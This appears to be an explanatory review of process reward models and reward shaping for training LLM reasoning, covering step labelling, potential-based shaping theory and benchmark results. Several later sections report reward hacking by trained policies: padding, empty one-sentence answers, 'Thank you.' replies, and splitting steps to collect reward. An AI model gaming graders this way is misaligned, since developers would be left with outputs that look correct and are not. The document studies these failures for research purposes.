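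A judge's labels can be less reliable for some kinds of steps than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge to train models that answer questions by searching for documents. The research team's own labels for 50 attempts matched the judge's 84% of the time. In a separate audit with a stronger model, agreement was high on answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52), and barely above chance on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps were labeled on whether they added useful new information, which is a much vaguer criterion than whether an answer is correct.

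### Rewards from a model trained on outcomes

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs no step labels. It trains a language model π_φ to predict whether the final answer is right, but defines the prediction in a particular way, as a comparison with a fixed reference model π_ref. The reward for token y_t, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens, is

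r_t = β · log [π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. The model's score for a whole response is the sum of these rewards, and training raises that sum for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. With β = 0.05, a token gets about +0.055 if π_φ assigns it three times the probability that π_ref does, and about −0.035 if π_φ assigns it half the probability. Gadetsky and colleagues explain that the score of a partial response acts as a Q-value, an estimate of the eventual reward from that point. PRIME's rewards are therefore closer to changes in this estimate than to judgments of correctness.

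Implicit PRMs do not find errors reliably. Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 31.3 on ProcessBench for EurusPRM-Stage2, which has seven billion parameters. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6 for the same model. One possible reason for the gap is that the scores have no natural cut-off between right and wrong, so the result depends on where the evaluator sets one. Fan and colleagues also trained their own implicit PRM on 197,000 solutions, and it reached 41.5.

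### Judges that reason before scoring

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. A generative PRM first writes out a check of the step and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The score is usually the probability of "yes" relative to "no". One such model, GenPRM, can also write code to check a step. Both GenPRM and another generative PRM, ThinkPRM, were trained on checks that were written by models of about 32 billion parameters and then filtered using sampled or human step labels.

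Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a model to label steps without giving it correct step labels to learn from. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it, labels each step, and then predicts whether the answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if not, regardless of its step labels. GRPO reinforces the whole output, so training changes the reasoning and step labels as well as the prediction.

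In one example, the proposed solution claims that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, because any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A model that examines this step detects that the solution applies the rule backwards and correctly predicts that its final answer is wrong. Reasoning that catches errors tends to earn more reward, so training makes it more common. According to LeanPRM's review of earlier work, RL Tango (2025) had already trained a generative step verifier from outcome rewards.

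TIPS used only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong to raise the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2. The table combines results from Fan and colleagues and from ProcessBench. Its models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

| Model | Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
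|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations | 31.5 |
| Implicit PRM, 4B | None, only outcomes | 41.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | People | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | People and a larger model | 59.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Sampled continuations and a larger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Sampled continuations and a judge | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | None, only outcomes | 85.2 |
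| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored highest. The comparison omits the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, which may well score higher. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concluded from its ProcessBench results that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. The result for TIPS counts against this conclusion, at least when the starting model can already reason well.

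Fan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why this works. They prove a lower limit on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome before reasoning) − H(prediction errors) − H(outcome once the steps are known)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the model has no idea before reasoning whether a solution is right (1 bit), its final prediction is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the correctness of the steps fully determines the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But it could meet this minimum by showing only whether the solution contains an error, not which step is wrong.

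This happened to some extent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions improved quickly while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The method also depended on the model reasoning before it gave its labels. Without that reasoning, training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are a particular concern, because TIPS rewards the model for predicting that they end correctly. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions have a right answer. A model that missed the errors in all 259 but made no other mistakes would still have an F1 of 79.4. TIPS scored 80.0, so its F1 alone doesn't show how well it handles these solutions.

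Gains were smaller outside mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first bad action in a record of an agent using tools, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to failures that don't come from one clearly wrong action, such as never looking for necessary evidence.

### Cutting reasoning into steps

Nearly all these methods require a way to mark where each step ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, which is a common choice. The ProcessBench team found that splitting this way left some steps without a complete thought and made others long paragraphs containing several. They removed the line breaks and had a 72-billion-parameter model insert new ones, then dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

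The size of the steps affects how much the policy can learn from a label. If one step contains both "5x = 6x − 7" and "so x = 7", a negative label doesn't show that the mistake is in the first part. A step that ends in the middle of an equation can't be judged. Small steps also require more sampling, since a trace with 200 paragraphs needs 1,600 continuations at eight per paragraph.

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into equal parts, up to a fixed maximum number, instead of searching for natural boundaries. To score the parts without continuations, it has the policy write a reference solution with the correct answer in view. A part scores well if some remaining stretch of the reference solution is more probable when the reasoning up to that point is visible than when it is masked. Equal parts can still split a thought in two. AdaptiveStep, another method in the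 survey by Zheng and colleagues, places the cuts according to the model's confidence. Agents that search or use tools have more natural boundaries, because each action can count as a step. PRIME needs no cuts because it scores every token.

Long reasoning traces often contain mistakes that the model later corrects, and labels that stop at the first mistake handle these traces badly. Suppose a model mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7, checks the result, goes back and answers 14. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, every step from the mistake onwards counts as incorrect, including the correction. A success score would probably fall at the mistake and rise again at the correction, so it could reward the policy for checking its work. Correctness scores could do the same only if annotators or judges kept labelling after the first mistake and decided whether each later step still depended on it.

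## When do step rewards leave the training objective unchanged?

The simplest way to use step scores is to add them to the outcome reward, but this can change what the policy learns to do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each plausible step earns 0.1. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.5. A rollout with twenty steps that restate the question, define unused variables and rewrite the same equation earns 2.0, even if its answer is wrong. A more accurate PRM might not help, because all twenty steps may be correct.

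The problem arose before language models, in a 1998 experiment on learning to ride a simulated bicycle, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied bonuses that a language model wrote for small grid-world games. They warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts, and they flag a run as suspicious when the average reward, including bonuses, is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed.

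### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. It requires a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for every state s. In a written solution, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential could be a PRM's estimate of the chance of success from there. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is

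F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards unless it is 1, as it often is in language model training. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus does not change the set of optimal policies (those with the highest expected total reward), whatever the potential.

For example, suppose the potential is 0.2 at the prompt, 0.5 after the first step, 0.8 after the second, and zero once the solution ends:

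| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Second step | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Final answer | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.2** |

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. With γ = 1 and N steps, the sum is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between Φ(s₀) and Φ(s_N) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final potential Φ(s_N) is zero, the step rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. In the example, a correct rollout receives a total of 0.8 and a wrong one receives −0.2, so the difference is still 1 regardless of how many steps each contains.

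The same argument works from any point in the solution. The bonuses remaining after state s add up to −Φ(s) whichever step the policy takes next, so the best next step remains the best. Klassen notes that the shift is the same for every policy. The bonuses therefore preserve the whole ranking of policies, including nearly optimal ones.

For the padded solution, the potential can be 0.1 times the number of plausible steps so far. Each step still adds 0.1, but the end of the rollout now subtracts 2.0 after twenty steps and 0.5 after five. The padded wrong answer gets a total of 0 and the short correct one gets 1.

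### Conditions

The easiest requirement to miss is that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can happen otherwise. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of zero, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse ending. Leaving out the last bonus doesn't fix this, because the potentials just before the two endings could differ in the same way.

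The rule also applies when a rollout reaches the length limit. In the worked example, a rollout that stops after the second step and keeps its potential of 0.8 earns +0.6, while a finished wrong answer gets −0.2. The policy would learn to reach the limit instead of answering. The training code must therefore set the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, even though the same text keeps its ordinary potential in a rollout that continues.

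The potential added at the end of one step must also be the one subtracted at the start of the next. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's rating of progress towards the current subgoal as the potential. Its proof relies on the usual cancellation, but its algorithm changes the subgoal between steps. Suppose an agent picks up a key and its potential for "get the key" reaches 1. The next bonus subtracts its potential for "open the door", which may be 0, so the 1 is never subtracted and the agent keeps it. Using the new subgoal to compute the potential at the end of each step would restore the cancellation. The paper's numerical check doesn't detect the problem, because each state in it has only one potential.

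Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal. In practice designers often do know more. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a weaker condition that is enough if the aim is only to avoid bad policies: every action that maximises the total process reward must also maximise the expected outcome. For instance, if step bonuses can never add up to more than 0.2, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one worth 1. The bonuses may still make the policy prefer long correct solutions to short ones.

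### Why the bonus cancels under GRPO

With one reward per rollout, GRPO adds all the bonuses in a rollout to its outcome reward before comparing rollouts. Since all the rollouts start from the same prompt, each rollout's bonuses add up to the same number. If that number is −0.2, four rollouts with outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 end up with 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but each rollout's difference from the mean stays the same, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. The bonuses therefore have no effect on training, and the developer gains nothing from the step scores.

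*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from the assumption that all reward arrives at the end, which is why a decisive step and a filler word get the same advantage. A potential can help only if the algorithm assigns credit step by step. One way is to give each step the outcome reward plus the bonuses from that step onwards:

| Step | Credit in a correct rollout | Credit in a wrong rollout |
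|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second step | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Final answer | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Each figure is the outcome minus the potential before the step. In the wrong rollout, the final answer is penalized most because the solution looked promising until then. Like the second network in Proximal Policy Optimization, the potential leaves the average update unchanged, and a good potential makes individual updates less noisy.

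Details of the algorithm can undo the cancellation. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for step scores subtracts the group's average step score from every step. In the worked example, the average bonus is about −0.07, so subtracting it adds about 0.07 to each step and gives longer rollouts higher totals.

GRPO learns nothing when all rollouts in a group fail, so some developers want a score that does not cancel. *RLVP* (2026) proposes using a checkable measure of partial progress, which it calls a verifiable potential, to create differences between the rollouts in such a group. If this measure is part of each rollout's total reward, it creates these differences only if its final value varies between rollouts. In that case, the measure changes the objective and the theorem no longer applies.

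### A learned reasoning score from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces. Every trace had reached the correct answer, so the model learned to score how sound, well organised and economical the reasoning was. The researchers then combined this score with an answer check:

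reward = v × (0.8 + 0.2q)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reasoning score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The paper includes a theorem that this reward has the same optimal policies as the answer check alone. The proof uses potential-based shaping.

The method doesn't meet the conditions. Its proof defines the potential as the reasoning score of the text so far multiplied by v, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. A partial solution doesn't determine that, so the potential is not a function of the state. The potential is also not zero at the end of the response. Because the proof sets it to zero at the prompt, the bonuses add up to the reasoning score of the finished response. Grześ showed that this leftover term can change the policy. If the final potential were zero, the reasoning score would drop out of the reward.

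The theorem's conclusion is also false. If two policies always answer correctly but have reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the answer check gives both a reward of 1, so both are optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, so the second is no longer optimal.

A weaker guarantee holds for a policy that can produce any response. It does best by always being correct, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns at least 0.8. A real model may have to give up some accuracy to get a higher reasoning score. A policy that is always correct with a reasoning score of 0.3 earns 0.86. One that is correct 90% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88, so training would favour the less accurate policy.

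The score can still be a good reward. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks was 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than with the answer check alone. They used GRPO with one reward per rollout, where a bonus that met the conditions would have had no effect, so the improvement came from changing the objective.

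### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a process reward should credit each step for progress, meaning the change in the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer. The probability of success after a step also depends on how good the position was before it. Suppose one step reduces that probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. If steps were scored only by the probability afterward, the first would score higher even though it lowered the chance of success.

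The researchers measure the change under a separate policy, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this change, using success rates from sampled continuations. The policy's credit for a step is

Q^π + α · A^μ

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the second term. In practice, the outcome of the rollout can stand in for Q^π. If a step in a failed rollout raises the prover's chance from 0.2 to 0.5, the +0.3 can offset some of the blame that the step would get from the outcome alone.

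Using the policy as its own prover does not change the direction of the average update. Standard policy gradient methods already reinforce each step in proportion to how much it changes the policy's own chance of success. Adding α times the same quantity multiplies the update by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

A very strong prover doesn't work either. If it can solve the problem from any position, its chance of success is close to 1 before and after every step, so the change is always near zero. The change is also near zero for a very weak prover, because it fails from almost every position. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the strong prover's chance of success itself, instead of the change. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still succeed from there.

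One way to make a somewhat stronger prover is to sample K solutions from the policy and keep the best. If the selection is perfect, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the policy's own chance. The table shows the change it would measure for two steps that each add 10 percentage points to the policy's chance:

| Prover | Step from 5% to 15% | Step from 50% to 60% |
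|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (K = 1) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | +0.29 | +0.04 |
| Best of 32 | +0.19 | 0.00 |

Best of 4 almost triples the signal on the hard problem, but it succeeds so often on the easier one that the step makes little difference. The right strength therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy.

Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one idealised update. The bound is higher when the measured changes in the prover's chance of success vary more across the policy's possible steps and agree better with the changes in the policy's own chance of success. The bound doesn't depend directly on the prover's strength, so a prover weaker than the policy can still help. In a toy task where the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, only provers of intermediate strength improved on outcome rewards.

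### How PAVs relate to the theorem

Over a whole rollout, the changes in the prover's chance of success add up to its final chance minus its initial one. Once the answer is written, the final chance is 1 or 0, the same as the outcome reward. This final potential can be nonzero, but it is harmless because it rewards only what the outcome reward already does. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves more generally that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas success scores can lead to worse policies.

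This cancellation applies to the total, but the formula by Setlur and colleagues credits each step only with its own change in the prover's chance of success. A step that raises that chance gets full credit, even if the policy usually fails from there. This helps the policy learn useful steps from failed rollouts, but the cancellation no longer keeps the objective unchanged. For example, if the prover can finish a geometry proof and the policy can't, the reward may keep encouraging the policy to start one. This is why the theory requires the prover and the policy to agree to some extent about which steps are good.

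### Results on Gemma 2 and later work

Setlur and colleagues trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024, on competition mathematics. They reported that automatically labelled process rewards had until then improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. With PAVs, training reached the accuracy of outcome-only training with 5 to 6 times fewer samples, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The sample count doesn't include the continuations needed to train the verifier.

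The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter policy, even though the policies being trained outperformed it within a few updates. The smaller model trained with PAVs solved some problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This fits the explanation that rewarding progress in failed rollouts helps the policy find new solutions.

A separate experiment used the verifiers to guide a search through possible next steps, with no further training. Accuracy was more than 8% higher than when an outcome reward model chose among finished solutions. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than with the 27-billion-parameter one.

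*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a later paper, includes a proof that supports using advantages rather than success scores. But it also shows that, under certain assumptions about how well the data cover the possible steps, an algorithm can learn from total rewards almost as efficiently as from step rewards. Outcome rewards therefore need not be much worse in principle, which weakens the general case for step rewards but doesn't contradict the measured gains.

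*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses PAVs as a baseline for its own step reward, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reimplements them with a best-of-4 prover. The second paper studies problems on which the policy earns no reward. The best-of-4 prover gives no signal if the policy's chance of success is zero from every position it reaches, because the chance that the best of four attempts succeeds is then also zero, and so is every measured change. Neither paper repeats the Gemma 2 comparison, so the evidence for the 5- to 6-fold saving still comes mainly from the original experiments on two small models.

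### What the theorem does not protect

Potential-based shaping leaves the objective unchanged, so it also preserves any faults in the outcome reward. A solver who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes still gets 1 more than a solver with a wrong answer, whatever the potential. To penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, a developer has to change the objective.

The theorem also compares policies by their total reward and doesn't describe how training moves from one policy to another. Suppose a PRM overrates one kind of opening step. If the algorithm credits each step with all the rewards that follow, later deductions cancel the error on average, leaving only added noise. If it counts rewards only one or two steps ahead, the opening step keeps its bonus and the deductions fall on later steps. A run that stops after a few hundred updates may then leave the policy favoring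 that kind of opening, which longer training would have corrected.

Preserving the objective can make learning harder. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three objective-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare and an agent needs a bonus for exploring. One of the methods gives the exploration bonus during the game and subtracts the total at the last step. None of the three did better than the ordinary exploration bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the objective. Forbes and colleagues got better results with a method that changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best, although the method relies on learned estimates to tell when that happens.

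## Do step rewards produce better models?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had tried PRMs, dropped them, and trained one of the strongest reasoning models of the time with rewards for correct final answers. Later studies on much smaller models found that step scores could do better than answer checks alone. The result depends largely on whether the PRM supplies the whole reward, adds to a reward for correct answers, or only helps choose the text the policy trains on.

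### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. Over 10,400 steps of GRPO, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's account of its early attempts with PRMs, which gives two more reasons: general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use preference models for general helpfulness, but only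 in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

R1-Zero learned to reason well without step rewards, but testing whether step rewards would have made it worse would require a second training run of the same size with a process reward model (PRM).

### PRM scores as the only reward

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, without checking answers. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success. In the other, the reward was the lowest step score from the Qwen team's PRM, which looks for the first error.

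| PRM | Reward | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence with no mathematics |

In the second run, every response became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for mistakes has no basis for giving it a low score.

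Training raised the policy's average Skywork reward on AIME 2025 problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% wasn't much of an improvement in reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%.

Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. A PRM's scores can therefore seem unaffected by style before training, and the PRM can still reward a style that the policy learns later.

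This was a harsh test because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. PRMs are more likely to help on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

### Adding up the steps or taking the worst one

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used about 8,000 easier competition problems. They trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and blamed much of the reward hacking on the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own and all later scores. Their method, PURE, gives each step the lowest score from that point on, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one. The table applies both rules to a failed solution with invented scores:

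| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Outlines a plan | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Training on the sum of step rewards encourages the policy to restate the problem and penalises it most for trying to solve it. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, the run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

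With worst-step credit and no answer checks, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked answers alone. It also reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. But these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Around training step 270, accuracy on the training problems fell sharply while the PRM reward kept rising.

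Worst-step credit stops the policy from raising its reward by adding steps, but the policy can still raise it by stopping early. If the response in the table ended after the plan, its worst score would be +0.8 instead of −0.6. The policies in these runs eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A standard PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the scores can't reflect whether a solution follows.

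### Human labels compared with a model's own

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare two PRMs, both built from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other, an unsupervised PRM, used no labels. To train the unsupervised PRM, the researchers gave the Qwen model several solutions in a row, each marked with a guess about where the first error was. They used the probabilities the model assigned to these marks to measure how plausible the guesses were, and trained the PRM to make more plausible guesses.

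They then trained three policies with each PRM as the only reward, repeating every run three times:

| Policy | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 steps | No hacking in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No hacking in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers from about step 30 | Single-step answers from about step 100 |

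In one single-step answer to a question about a parabola, the policy wrote that it would use the two given points, then stopped. The unsupervised PRM scored this 0.98. The step is correct on its own, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that most PRMs treat steps in isolation.

To find out why the two PRMs led to different shortcuts, the researchers trained a third with ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this third PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a whole solution as one long step, and the empty answers did not return. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, although it's still unclear what in the human labels made empty answers earn such high rewards.

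Both mathematics models were more accurate when trained with the unsupervised PRM than with the answer check. Averaged over three benchmarks, the smaller model scored 47.3% with the PRM and 43.2% with the answer check, and the larger model scored 54.3% and 52.6%. Cheng and colleagues had called reward hacking inevitable when a PRM is the only reward. It did not occur in these runs, which lasted 532 steps, but it might have appeared in a longer run.

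### Testing a PRM before training

Developers can look for some weaknesses in a PRM without training a policy. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) compared five PRMs' scores for 4,687 solutions before and after edits meant to leave the solutions' correctness unchanged. The edits added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly".

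If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding *m* steps to a solution with *k* steps changes it by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old ones)

Suppose the scores for a solution's six steps average 0.6, and the policy adds four restatements that score 0.9 each. The average rises to 0.72, although the solution is no better. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, padding raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to the order of the steps, and reordering them lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229. Some of that drop may be justified, because annotators found that 11.3% of the reorderings they checked had broken the reasoning. Adding confident phrases had less effect, raising scores by more than 10% for at most 13.9% of solutions with any PRM.

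These tests can reveal a weakness, but they don't predict which one a policy will exploit. The main weakness they revealed in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was padding, yet the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained with this PRM learned to write almost nothing. The reward was the lowest step score, so adding steps would not normally raise it.

### Adding a checked outcome

An empty answer earns nothing from an answer check, so combining the two rewards should make this shortcut less attractive. Cheng and colleagues added answer checks for a random tenth of the problems, about 800 in all, and kept the PRM reward with worst-step credit for every problem. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks:

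| Policy | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combined reward did best for all three models, even though it used a tenth as many checked answers as training on checked answers alone. But the largest gain, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came mostly from AMC 2023, a benchmark with 40 questions, where the combined reward led to nine more correct answers. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. The gains for the other two models were spread more evenly across benchmarks and were still about 3.5 points without AMC 2023.

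The project's training notes, *Logs of PURE*, suggest that the answer check may matter more than how the step scores are combined. When all 8,000 problems had checked answers, training was stable even with summed credit, and average accuracy reached 51.2%. With worst-step credit, average accuracy was 48.3% with 80 checked answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. More checked answers didn't consistently help, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

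Gadetsky and colleagues had less success with the same mixture. All three policies still hacked the PRM trained on human labels when a tenth of the problems had answer checks, and in one run the hacking started earlier than it did without the checks. Adding checks to the unsupervised PRM barely changed average accuracy. One possible reason is that an empty answer still earned the full PRM reward on the other 90% of problems.

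The weight given to the PRM's step rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check. The run collapsed within five training steps after these responses first appeared. The PRM could in principle have scored them lower, but its training data contained no examples of such responses.

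### Sparing the steps before the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked every answer and used the PRM only to find the first error in wrong solutions. Of 3,000 wrong solutions they had examined, 88% began with at least one correct step. The first error came about a third of the way through on average, so ordinary GRPO penalises a lot of sound reasoning.

VPPO gives every token in a correct solution a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group average from each value, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one solution in a group of four is correct, and the other three each make their first error 40% of the way through. Each wrong solution averages 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the group average is (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.4.

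| Tokens | Answer check only | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Wrong rollouts, before the first error | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| Wrong rollouts, from the first error onwards | −0.25 | −0.4 |

If all four rollouts are wrong, the answer check provides no information, but VPPO still rewards the steps before the errors. If two are correct, the group average rises to 0.6 and the steps before the errors in the other two get −0.1. For the most capable of their three models, Liu and colleagues therefore set any negative value for these steps to zero.

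The researchers compared VPPO with GRPO and with a simple mixture, which averages the PRM's step scores, combines the average with the correctness of the answer, and applies the result to the whole response. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question:

| Policy | GRPO with checked answers | Simple mixture | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
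| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Every model did worse when step scores were added the simple way than when training only checked answers. Because all the tokens in a response received the same advantage, training kept the PRM's scoring errors but lost the information about where the mistake was. VPPO beat GRPO by a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points, though the two also differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation. The gain was consistent across the three models, and the PRM added only about 10% to the time per training step.

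VPPO limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the PRM's mistakes, because no part of a wrong solution can be worth more than 0.5, while a correct solution is always worth 1. In an early version, the policy still hacked the reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps. A long step with an error near its end goes entirely unrewarded, but when it is split up, most of its text falls in steps before the error, which can be rewarded. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by withholding the reward from the last stretch of text before the first error. They made this stretch as long as the prompt, based on trial and error.

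### Using a PRM to guide sampling

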